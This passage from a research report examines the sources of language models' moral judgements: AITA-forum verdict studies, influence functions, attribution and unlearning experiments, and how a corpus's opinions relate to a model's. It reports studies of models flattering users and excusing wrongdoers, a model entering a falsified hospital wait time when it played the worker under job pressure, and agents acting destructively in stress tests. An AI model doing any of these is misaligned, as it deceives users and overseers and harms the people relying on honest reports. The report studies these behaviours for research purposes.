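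A change can also be systematic. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, rewrote each of 11,270 AITA posts to cover every combination of male and female poster and other party. Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2 percent of verdicts (Llama 3.1 70B) and 19.1 percent (Qwen 32B). Some of these changes are random variation, but random changes would favour men and women equally, and 64 to 73 percent of these favoured women. The other party's gender mattered more than the poster's. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the poster by between 2.7 and 9.2. In one example, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

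### Values in advice

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely supply a list of five verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also gave the models each story from their sample without instructions and had another model classify the replies. The share of replies that blamed only the poster fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent. In about a fifth of the replies to unedited posts, the models gave no verdict and mostly offered support and practical suggestions.

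The exact figures are less certain than the direction. Two people sorted 100 of these replies into the five verdicts and agreed on only 66.1 percent of them, though they agreed on 88.7 percent when deciding only whether the reply blamed the poster. The researchers had also balanced the sample to include equal numbers of four verdicts, so 38.2 percent isn't a natural rate of blame. But the models were judging the same stories, so testing a model by asking it for a verdict can make it look much sterner than its users would find it.

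Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found similar leniency. They gave 11 models 2,000 AITA posts on which the forum's verdict was YTA. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Because the sample included only posts with that verdict, the figure measures how often the models excuse someone the forum has condemned, not how often models and the forum disagree in general.

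The same study suggests why. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received advice about a conflict from either a flattering model or a more critical one. They rated the flattering model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted that model more. Developers who train models on users' preferences may therefore be rewarding leniency without meaning to.

### Acting against its own judgement

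To test the fourth sense, researchers need to put the model in a situation where it has to act. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built 248 such scenarios for *Principled Under Pressure*, using Claude and GPT models to write them rather than taking them from a forum. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and the hospital gets a bonus if the average is under 30. The director has said the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can record the true figure, enter 29 minutes or ask for an extension.

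The model answers twice, in separate conversations. In one, it reads about Dana in the third person and decides which option is right. In the other, it is told that it is Dana and picks an option. OLMo 3 7B Instruct consistently judged that Dana should record the true figure. But when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19 percent of the scenarios that passed a screening, OLMo 3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. The screening kept scenarios in which the model was at least sometimes tempted, so the figure does not describe its behaviour in general. The model also reasons before it judges but acts by giving a single letter. To account for this imbalance, each scenario had a twin with the pressure removed, where the model acted against its judgement 10 percent of the time. The difference between the two rates is barely distinguishable from zero. A more sensitive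 measure, based on the probabilities the model gives to each option, puts the effect of pressure at about 5 points, with a range of 2 to 9, so the effect is small but probably real.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 started from the same base model but went through different post-training. Reblitz-Richardson found the gap between judgement and action in Meta's version but detected none in Tulu 3. Both models were pretrained on the same forum threads, so those threads alone can't explain the difference.

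The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds a wider gap between moral judgement and behaviour in stress tests where models act as autonomous agents. Some models that score well on moral judgement act destructively when their goals conflict. These tests, and questions about whether an AI would deceive its developers, are even further from what AITA could measure.

### From agreement to cause

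A model trained on a lot of Reddit text may agree with Reddit because of that training. But the agreement establishes that the training is the cause only if nothing else can explain it.

A model that had memorised the verdict on a particular Reddit post could repeat it without having any view on similar cases. That would be an effect of Reddit, but not a disposition. Several of the studies guard against this by using recent posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that, as far as they could tell, were written after the models' training data ended, although not every developer had published a cutoff date.

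GPT-4o mini must have been recognising a type of story, rather than remembering specific posts, when it flagged more than nine in ten of the rewritten posts as AITA. In the 2025 version of the paper, Russo and colleagues note that the posts were newer than the GPT models' training data. The 7.2 percent figure also doesn't show how much of the forum was in that data, since a model that flagged every first-person account of a family row would get much the same result.

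Recognising the type of post can still affect a model's verdict. A model that has learned that AITA readers usually excuse the poster can match most of their verdicts without weighing the facts. This doesn't explain all of the agreement between models and people, because they still agreed on the clearest dilemmas after the team removed the signs of the forum.

Those clear dilemmas have a different problem, because models could have learned the verdicts from the wider culture instead of from AITA. Nearly everyone condemns emptying a sister's savings account. The same judgement appears in novels, sermons and advice columns, and the people who rate answers for AI companies presumably share it. Models agree with the forum most where its readers are nearly unanimous, and these are generally the cases where every other source would give the same verdict. The best evidence would come from posts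 on which AITA differs from the wider public, because researchers could then check which group's verdicts the models' answers match.

Models judge male posters more harshly than female ones, and AITA's readers do too, according to the earlier work by De Candia and colleagues. This similarity does not show that models learned the tendency from AITA, because they could have picked it up from almost any large collection of human writing. Psychologists described the tendency to see women more favourably in 1994, long before the forum existed.

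Later training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it could raise a model's agreement with AITA even if the model had never seen a thread from the forum. About three quarters of the forum's verdicts excuse the poster, so if preference training makes a model more lenient, its verdicts may match more of the forum's. Later training could also hide the forum's influence, since a base model might learn a forum's severity in pretraining and then lose it when developers train it to be supportive. The finding that models excuse half of the posters whom AITA condemned therefore doesn't show that forum text had no influence on those models. Tracking a model's value rankings through its training stages, as researchers have done with OLMo 3, separates these effects better than testing the finished assistant.

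The verdicts of the seven models in the 2025 study differ so much that training on the forum can't fully explain them. The models' training data was mostly secret, but differences in web data are unlikely to explain why Llama 2 blamed 79 percent of posters and PaLM 2 only 7 percent. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with values. Llama 2 7B was a small model that often gave inconsistent answers, and it may have handled the five labels badly.

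A model can closely match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (September 2026) compared five models with two groups of people (125 and 742). The models and the people used six-point scales to rate the character and possible motives of a doctor who had either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

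Both people and models rated a doctor's character higher when the doctor reported fraud. The rating rose by 1.23 points in the smaller group of people and by 0.62 to 2.61 points across the models. They differed on the doctor's motives. People rated the doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others (a change of −0.01) and as more likely to want to harm a colleague (+0.66). Every model rated the wish to help as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none increased its rating of the wish to harm as much as people did.

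Wu and Dreher don't claim to know why, but they list training data, post-training, prompt wording and different uses of the rating scale as possible causes. The people in their study were survey participants, not Reddit users, so the result doesn't show that models differ from AITA in the same way. Still, it is a reason to treat a shared verdict as weak evidence of a shared source. A study that recorded only verdicts would count a model and a forum as agreeing if both praised the doctor, even if only the forum wondered whether there was a grudge behind the doctor's actions.

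## Influence: tracing moral answers to training documents

A training document influences a model's answer if the answer would have been different without it. Suppose a model says that a woman who lied to get out of babysitting was in the wrong. A forum thread condemning a similar lie influenced that answer only if a model trained on everything except the thread would have been less likely to give it. This is a counterfactual claim, so agreement between a model and a forum, however close, can't establish it.

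The direct way to test whether a forum thread influenced a model's moral answers is to train the model again without the thread and compare the answers. That takes a whole training run for each document, and OLMo 3's corpus has more than a billion documents. Training data attribution methods estimate which documents contributed to an output. Some use the model's weights, while others only search the training text for words from the model's output.

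### The influence function

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training document had slightly more weight. It uses the finished model, so nobody has to retrain anything. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the standard formula. In simpler notation, it is:

influence of d on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here d is a training document and q is a query, which consists of a question and the answer researchers want to trace. The gradient g(d) lists how fast the model's prediction penalty on d would change if each weight were increased slightly. Training on d adjusts the weights to lower this penalty. The gradient g(q) is the same list for the answer. When the two gradients point the same way, training on d also makes the answer more probable.

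H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves around the finished weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks a document's effect in directions where the penalty curves sharply, because many documents already hold the weights in place there and one more can hardly shift them. It enlarges the effect in flat directions, where a single document can move the weights a long way.

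A toy model with two weights shows why this matters. One weight controls how strongly the model condemns lies, and the other controls how much it writes like a forum user. (No weight in a real model has such a tidy job.) The query is the babysitting story with the answer "wrong". Document A is an advice column that condemns a man for lying to his boss. Document B is a forum thread that excuses a woman for lying to get out of a wedding. The invented numbers show how much the penalty on each text falls when a weight rises by one small unit:

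| Text | Condemning lies | Forum style |
|---|---|---|
| Query with the answer "wrong" | 2 | 1 |
| Document A (column, condemns) | 3 | 0 |
| Document B (thread, excuses) | −1 | 4 |

Without the Hessian, the influence of A is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6, and the influence of B is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 2. Thread B's readers excused the liar, but the thread appears to support the answer "wrong" because it is written in the same style as the query. Suppose the curvature is 1 for condemning lies and 10 for forum style, which is higher because every forum page in the corpus helps determine the style. Dividing by the curvature leaves A at 6 but changes B to −2 + 4/10 = −1.6, so B now correctly counts against the answer.

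We divide these scores by the number of training documents to get each document's effect. If the toy corpus has 1,000 documents and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, removing A would lower the probability to about 0.497, and removing B would raise it to about 0.501.

Real language models don't meet the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the penalty, but developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections change what the formula estimates. Retraining also gives a slightly different model each time, and these differences can obscure the effect of one document.

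The most serious problem with using the formula to study forum debate is that it can miss the effects of groups of threads. If 10,000 threads condemn the same kind of lie, removing any one of them may change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the others, but removing all of them might change a great deal. Every thread can therefore have a low score even if the forum as a whole has a large effect.

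### Cheaper approximations

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 49 billion billion entries. Influence functions were impractical for large language models until Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion weights, using a family of approximations called K-FAC that breaks the Hessian into smaller pieces by layer. Sindlinger and colleagues write that the early findings were mostly about surface features of the text, and that more abstract connections appeared in larger models.

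Ruis and colleagues (2024) then used a similar method on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Factual answers depended on relatively few documents, while reasoning drew on a broader range. Even for facts, the 500 highest-scoring documents included one that supported the answer in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

TrackStar needs less compute and can handle more documents. It compresses each document's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. It replaces the Hessian with a measure of how the compressed gradients vary together across a sample of text. Finally, it scales every compressed gradient to the same length and measures how closely the direction of each document's gradient matches that of the query's.

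The scaling stops a few documents with very large gradients from topping every list, but it also discards information about the size of the effect. A TrackStar score can therefore be used to rank documents, but not to show that a thread raised the probability of "wrong" from, for example, 0.4 to 0.5.

### Matching the words

OLMoTrace searches the training data for word-for-word matches with a model's output, but it doesn't estimate how much the matching passages influenced that output. An index called Infini-gram makes the search fast enough to run over trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword relevance.

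If a model repeated an AITA reply word for word, this kind of search could find the original. But a model may learn to condemn broken promises from thousands of threads without repeating a phrase from any of them. It may also use a stock phrase that appears in thousands of documents, none of which affected its verdict.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used OLMoTrace to look for the sources of the moral reasoning produced by OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. They traced 26,382 English answers that the model gave to questions from four collections of moral problems. The model had to reason step by step before deciding whether an action was permissible.

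More than 90 percent of the matching documents came from one large web crawl, DCLM. By stage, 96.4 percent came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from midtraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. These shares are weak evidence about which stage shaped the model's ethics, because pretraining contains nearly all of the text and phrases about cooking would mostly match there too.

Only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in the answers were part of a match. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap, so copying doesn't seem to explain the model's successes. But the search settings capped the density of matched passages at 0.05, which may have kept the overall figure low.

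About 86 percent of the matched tokens were in the model's step-by-step reasoning and about 1 percent were in the decision. Farid and colleagues take this as further evidence against memorised verdicts. The evidence is weak because a decision is a short label with few words to match. A model could have memorised that an act is "impermissible" without OLMoTrace finding a match.

The list of most frequently matched sources for the English answers includes:

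| Source | Matches |
|---|---|
| Textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management | 10,923 |
| Debate.org page on utilitarianism and its rivals | 10,278 |
| Pastor's blog post comparing abortion with the Holocaust | 8,159 |
| LessWrong post on consequentialism | 4,729 |

The debate.org page is the closest of these to a forum argument, but it is about which moral theory is best, so it falls outside informal moral debate. The list probably overrepresents theory because the model's explanations often used terms such as "utilitarianism" and "deontology", and an exact-word search finds pages that contain them. The search would miss a thread saying "you ruined your sister's wedding", even though such a thread could have influenced the model more.

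Some matches are plainly irrelevant. One of the most common sources for the model's Chinese answers, with 585 matches, was an article about the design of a restaurant. Farid and colleagues warn that the matches do not show which documents caused a judgement.

The study's broader conclusion is that models form general moral ideas from varied text instead of reproducing it. The tested models' verdicts differed considerably across six languages, but their reasoning was more alike, with utilitarian reasoning the most common in every language except Hindi. The matched sources also differed by language. However, the analysis of reasoning used Qwen3.5 27B, while the tracing used OLMo 2, and it is hard to explain one model's reasoning by another's training data. Low overlap makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the general ideas could have come from forums, textbooks or post-training.

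### Which web pages support social reasoning

In June 2026, Matlin and colleagues applied TrackStar to OLMo 3 7B in the most extensive attribution study relevant to forum debate. They scored 5,678,621 documents, about 10.5 billion tokens, from the 576 combinations of topic and format in the WebOrganizer scheme. The whole project used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip.

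The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers people's feelings, motives and likely reactions. For example, a question might be how a man feels after his friends forget his birthday. The other three tests are ARC-Challenge, which covers science reasoning, and two parts of MMLU, one on knowledge of the social sciences and one on knowledge of science and mathematics.

For each test, the researchers averaged the gradients of all the questions paired with their correct answers. They compared this average with the gradient of each document, then averaged the document scores within each category. They converted these category averages to z-scores, so a category with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average category for that test.

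They computed the document gradients with the base model but the query gradients with the Instruct version, which follows the test format more reliably. Because the candidates were all pretraining documents, the method couldn't attribute any part of an answer to post-training, even though the model answering the questions had gone through it.

SocialIQA drew on different text from the other tests. Across the 576 categories, its scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with theirs, while the other three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Pages about literature and social life scored above average for SocialIQA and below average for the rest. A below-average score means only that a page's gradient supports the answers less than average, not that the page is harmful.

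Among formats, customer support had the highest average for SocialIQA (1.07), followed by technical documentation (0.44) and FAQ pages (0.35). Matlin and colleagues also name question-and-answer forums among the leading formats, though these are outside the top three. Here are some of the 20 highest-scoring categories, with figures for the kind of language they contain:

| Rank | Topic and format | Mean words per page | Second-person pronouns per 1,000 words | Mental-state words per 1,000 words |
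|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literature, customer support | 245 | 33.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | Industrial, documentation | 5,738 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Health, documentation | 7,473 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | Social life, Q&A forum | 1,148 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| 14 | Home and hobbies, creative writing | 870 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| 17 | Art and design, comment section | 1,202 | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| | All sampled pages | | 11.4 | 5.1 |

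The top category, "customer support" for literature, has a very high z-score of 16.0. Matlin and colleagues describe its pages as short questions and answers from book clubs, full of dialogue. Discussing why a character left home could plausibly help a model predict how people feel. Some of these pages may also contain informal moral debate, if members argue about whether the character was right to leave, but the researchers don't report how many do.

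The book-club category had a z-score of 17.6 for SocialIQA questions the model answered correctly and 4.5 for those it got wrong. So the category is associated with correct answers, not just with questions about people.

It is harder to explain why industrial manuals ranked second. Documentation scored well on all four tests, including the science ones, so it may help with a general skill, such as handling a formal list of options. Half of the top 20 categories for SocialIQA are conversational or personal, and the other half are manuals, legal notices, tables and similar text.

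The category combining social life and comment sections, where most AITA threads would fall, isn't in the top 20, although the related category of social life and Q&A forums is ninth. Academic writing about literature, which would include philosophy papers, is also missing from the top 20. Both missing categories could still score above average, and a category average could easily hide a few very influential threads.

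### Unlearning as a check

A high attribution score is an estimate, so Matlin and colleagues tested it by intervening on the model. They used unlearning, which trains a finished model to predict chosen documents worse while still predicting others well. If the chosen documents supported a skill, unlearning them should damage that skill.

For each of 24 topics, the team made the base model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a given test. In a separate run, it made the model forget 200 random documents from the same topic. Using random documents from the same topic matters, because otherwise any extra damage might come from forgetting the topic in general. Three repetitions gave 72 comparisons per test:

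| Test | Median extra loss of accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The base model started at 80.3 percent on SocialIQA, and the extra loss of 1.6 points is modest but clear. For the two parts of MMLU, the intervals include zero. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the documents scored as important did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. The scoring procedure evidently identified useful documents for social reasoning, but it didn't reliably do so for the other skills.

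Unlearning itself also damages the model. Making it forget random documents from the entire corpus lowered SocialIQA accuracy about as much as making it forget any one of many individual topics. A model pushed to forget something it learned also isn't the same as one that never saw it. Retraining without the documents would be a better test, but it would take much more compute.

Another experiment suggests that attribution scores understate the importance of text about social life. Matlin and colleagues tested three skills from ToMBench, a set of questions about other people's minds: understanding hints, spotting a faux pas and explaining why people say things that aren't literally true. When they made the model forget social-life pages, its accuracy fell by 12 points more than in a control on the main measure and 24 points more on another. Making it forget science pages had almost no effect.

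Spotting a faux pas is fairly close to moral judgement, so this is one of the more supportive results for the idea that everyday social text shapes a model's ethics. But the result comes from only nine combinations of skill and repetition, and the social-life topic includes blogs, news and advice pages as well as forums.

This result also raises doubts about the attribution method. Making the model forget the topic of social life did the most damage, yet that topic had only a middling attribution score for these questions. Across topics, the rankings by attribution and by damage had a correlation of about zero.

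### The moral tests

Matlin and colleagues also traced several tests of moral judgement, which they treated as additional checks. Before interpreting any scores, they measured whether the model could answer the questions better than by guessing:

| Test | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) | Category with the highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU moral and humanities subjects | 1,652 | 53.3 | 25 | Literature, customer support |
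| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5 | 50 | Social life, documentation |
| ETHICS, without its justice questions | 17,263 | 56.6 | 50 | Industrial, documentation |
| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0 | 20 | Politics, legal notices |

ETHICS should be the most useful of these, because some of its scenarios come from AITA. But the model scored barely above chance on it, even after the researchers excluded the justice questions, on which it scored 42.6 percent. If a model can hardly do a task, tracing its correct answers won't reveal much about where the ability comes from.

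The top category for ETHICS also depends on the measure. Industrial documentation ranks first by average score, but customer-support pages about adult content rank first when only the highest-scoring documents are counted. Neither is a believable source of moral judgement. No social-life category appears in the top 20 by average score, even though ETHICS includes AITA scenarios. I would not read this as evidence against forum influence, because the rest of the ranking makes so little sense.

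The low accuracy may have more to do with the model's size and how it was prompted than with the questions. When Farid and colleagues let the larger OLMo 2 32B reason step by step, it scored between 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1 on the English parts of ETHICS. Tracing a model that can do the task might give a more sensible list.

The MMLU subjects are a better test of the method because the model scored well above chance on them. Book-club pages again rank first, followed by industrial documentation. However, these are exam questions with correct answers, so they measure what a student of ethics would know. For MoralExceptQA, whose questions are about when it is acceptable to break a rule, the top two categories both concern social life. This is weak evidence, though, because the test has only 148 questions and the leading category contains just 436 documents.

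Neither comment sections about social life nor academic writing about literature reaches the top 20 for any of the four tests. On this evidence, forum debate and academic philosophy don't stand out as sources of moral answers.

### What the OLMo 3 study leaves open

SocialIQA measures a model's accuracy, not its ethical disposition. If book-club pages help a model understand how the sister in the babysitting story feels, they help with something moral judgement requires, but they don't determine what the model judges to be right or wrong.

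The equal sampling also means that the scores reflect the effect per document and don't account for how many documents each category has. The book-club category has only about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, out of roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in the classified part of the corpus, so a category with a much lower score could easily have a larger total effect. Multiplying the z-scores by volume wouldn't give the total effect, because they only rank categories against one another.

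About 13 percent of the distinct documents had no category. These included Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers, code and mathematics, so the study can't compare forum threads with Wikipedia's articles on ethics.

All of these results come from one model and one corpus. The project page for *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists repeats on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, as still in progress. Those models have their own pretraining corpora, so the repeats should show whether the book-club result is peculiar to Dolma 3.

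### How far to trust the scores

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the kind of test that influence functions had been missing. They trained small models in pairs, one on the full data and the other without any sentence they could find that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. They then took the questions that only the model with the full data got right. They could be fairly confident that the removed sentences mattered for these questions, so they checked whether influence functions would find them.

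On average, the removed sentences did get higher scores than the rest. This supports the decision to average scores over whole categories in the OLMo 3 study. Lists of individual documents were much less dependable. With the best method for each property, these are the largest shares of the top ten sentences that had the property:

| Property | Share of the top ten (%) |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers, as in "there are few cars" | 86 |
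| Word order in certain questions | 51 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51 |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself" | 30 |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35 |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26 |

Since each search covered about five million sentences, even 26 percent is far better than chance. But simple keyword matching with BM25 found the reflexive pronouns every time. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the weakest method, as the toy example would suggest.

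Many of the other high-scoring sentences were only loosely related to the question. For facts in Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. The moral equivalent might be a page about sisters and babysitting that doesn't judge anyone. It could still influence the answer by raising the probability of the right words, but it would tell a reader little about the source of the model's values.

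About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single word more weight in a very short text. Matlin and colleagues used the same scaling, and their top category has unusually short pages. Length can't fully explain that category's ranking, because truncated pages are often even shorter and scored below average for SocialIQA.

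Moral judgement is likely to be harder to trace than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences, but removing the sentences about facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, because the models could often get the answer from indirect evidence. A tendency to condemn lies probably depends on far more varied text than knowing the capital of Poland does. They also used small models, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training, and trained each one only once.

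There is more direct evidence that influence functions may work poorly for values. IF-Guide, which presents a method for making models less toxic, found that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying harmful training records. Kowal and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that they tend to pick out documents about the general subject of a query instead of the trait under study. For example, tracing a cruel answer about a wedding might mostly turn up pages about weddings rather than cruelty.

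One remedy is to trace the difference between two answers. For an AITA post, researchers could score each document for the verdict that the poster was wrong, then subtract its score for the verdict that the poster was not. If a document only helps the model write about weddings or choose from a list, its two scores would tend to cancel out. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this kind of subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words such as "anymore", but made little difference for the other properties. Matlin and colleagues traced only the correct answers, which may be why industrial manuals scored highly on so many tests.

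## Corpus opinion and model opinion: correlation and intervention

Attribution methods start from a single answer and search for the training documents that influenced it. Another approach compares the opinions expressed across a whole corpus with those of a model trained on it. If a corpus contains more text in favour of a view than against it, the model may favour that view too. Researchers can test this by measuring the correlation between corpus opinion and model opinion, or by changing the text and checking whether the model's opinions change with it.

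Nearly all of this work is about politics. Political opinions are easier to label than moral judgments about personal disputes, and questionnaires for measuring them already exist. The results therefore apply to moral debate on forums only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some cases than in others.

### Political opinion in training data

In the broadest comparison, Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of four other datasets, and used all of a sixth. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left- or right-leaning. When one model chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

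| Training data | Stage and model | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT examples | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
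| DPO pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The true ratios could be higher, because when this method was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

A ratio doesn't reveal what the documents argue for, so another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has this stance:

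stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile, 971 documents support a larger welfare state and 447 oppose it, so the stance is (971 − 447)/(971 + 447), or 0.37. A stance of 1 would mean that every document with an opinion was in favour.

To get matching figures for the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

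Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's was 0.88. For the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, it was 0.92. After SFT, the model's correlation with the SFT data was 0.96, and after DPO, its correlation with the DPO data was 0.93. For Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation was 0.88. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66, which isn't statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

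In two of the three model families, the models' opinions matched those in the corpus before any post-training. Base models held their opinions less consistently than assistants did, but OLMo 3 leaned the same way on the issues at every stage of training. A company whose assistant leans left may not have introduced that leaning in post-training.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already have separate internal directions for the five moral foundations it examined, and that post-training strengthens or weakens these directions instead of creating them. But such a direction is evidence of moral knowledge, not of a disposition, since a model needs some representation of loyalty even to predict a post that mocks loyalty.

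### Why eight issues prove little

A correlation over eight points is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's runs from −0.09 to 0.93. The eight issues also aren't fully independent, since people who want a larger welfare state tend to want more environmental protection too.

Four of the eight policies are conventionally left-wing and four are right-wing. Based on the published document counts, the answers of a hypothetical survey respondent who fully supports the first four and fully opposes the rest would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than those of Falcon2, the model trained on it. Any model that leans left on most issues will therefore score around 0.9, regardless of where that leaning came from.

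The corpora also take nearly interchangeable stances, with correlations ranging from 0.93 to 0.997 (the highest is between RefinedWeb and the Pile). The three model families share no training data, so the pattern can't come from a single shared dataset. A shared culture is still a possible explanation, because much the same population wrote all of these web pages. A model trained on RefinedWeb would therefore match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb.

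Five of the seven pairs come from OLMo 3 at different stages, so the average is less well supported than it looks. The post-training data also lean the same way as the pretraining data, and the SFT examples take a significantly stronger stance on five of the eight issues. When every stage shifts opinion in the same direction, the model's final opinion can't show which stage had the most influence. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a causal finding.

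The study provides little evidence about forum text in particular because its samples mix forums with news, blogs and other text. Falcon2 trained on a separate Reddit dataset, but the comparison used RefinedWeb, the web-crawl part of its training data.

### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), used more questions and added a comparison with the public. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with each decision. The cases vary more than a set of party policies would. For instance, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that employers may not fire people for being gay.

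The researchers searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of a human annotator, so the corpus scores are fairly noisy. Eight models answered the survey questions 30 times each.

Two versions of the original OLMo were trained on Dolma, one of the five corpora. Their answers correlated with the opinions in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, but neither version's answers correlated significantly with those of the surveyed public. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched any human group in the study.

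This partly answers the objection about shared culture. The models resemble what people and organisations write online, whereas if they had simply absorbed what Americans think, they should resemble the survey too. This mildly supports the idea that forums influence models, since forums are part of that writing.

But the match can't be traced to a particular corpus. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma. Most of the models correlated with the same three corpora, whether or not they had trained on them. The text about these cases is also unlikely to be mostly forum argument. The one document Xu and colleagues reproduce is an article about Barack Obama's record on gun control.

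They also looked for a link between OLMo's opinions and its post-training data, and found no significant correlation. I would give this null result almost no weight as evidence that post-training hardly matters. The SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10, so a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. Post-training can also change an opinion without mentioning the subject, for example by rewarding cautious answers in general.

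### Forum text against news text

Only an intervention can show that text changes a model's opinions. The best-known one, in Feng, Park and colleagues' *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), directly compares forums with news.

They assembled six corpora of about the same size, covering left, centre and right for both Reddit and news outlets. The centre Reddit corpus came from subreddits that aren't about politics. They used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus.

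To measure the effect, they used the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. One of them is "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." The answers produce a social score, from liberal to conservative, and an economic score, from left to right, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks and can't hold a conversation, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". These are the average changes they report for RoBERTa:

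| Additional text | Change in social values | Change in economic values |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Training on Reddit shifted the model's social values two and a half times as far as training on news did, while news shifted its economic values further. The largest single shift came from left-leaning Reddit, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Training for longer on more text didn't push the model to the extremes.

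This appears to be the most direct evidence that forum text has a special influence on social values, but the averages are odd. A six-point shift from one of the three Reddit corpora would by itself bring the average size of the three shifts to at least 2.0, so the figure of 1.60 can't be that average. Perhaps shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If so, the table shows the net drift from each source, not how strongly each kind of text moved the model, and the contrast between Reddit and news is less informative than it looks.

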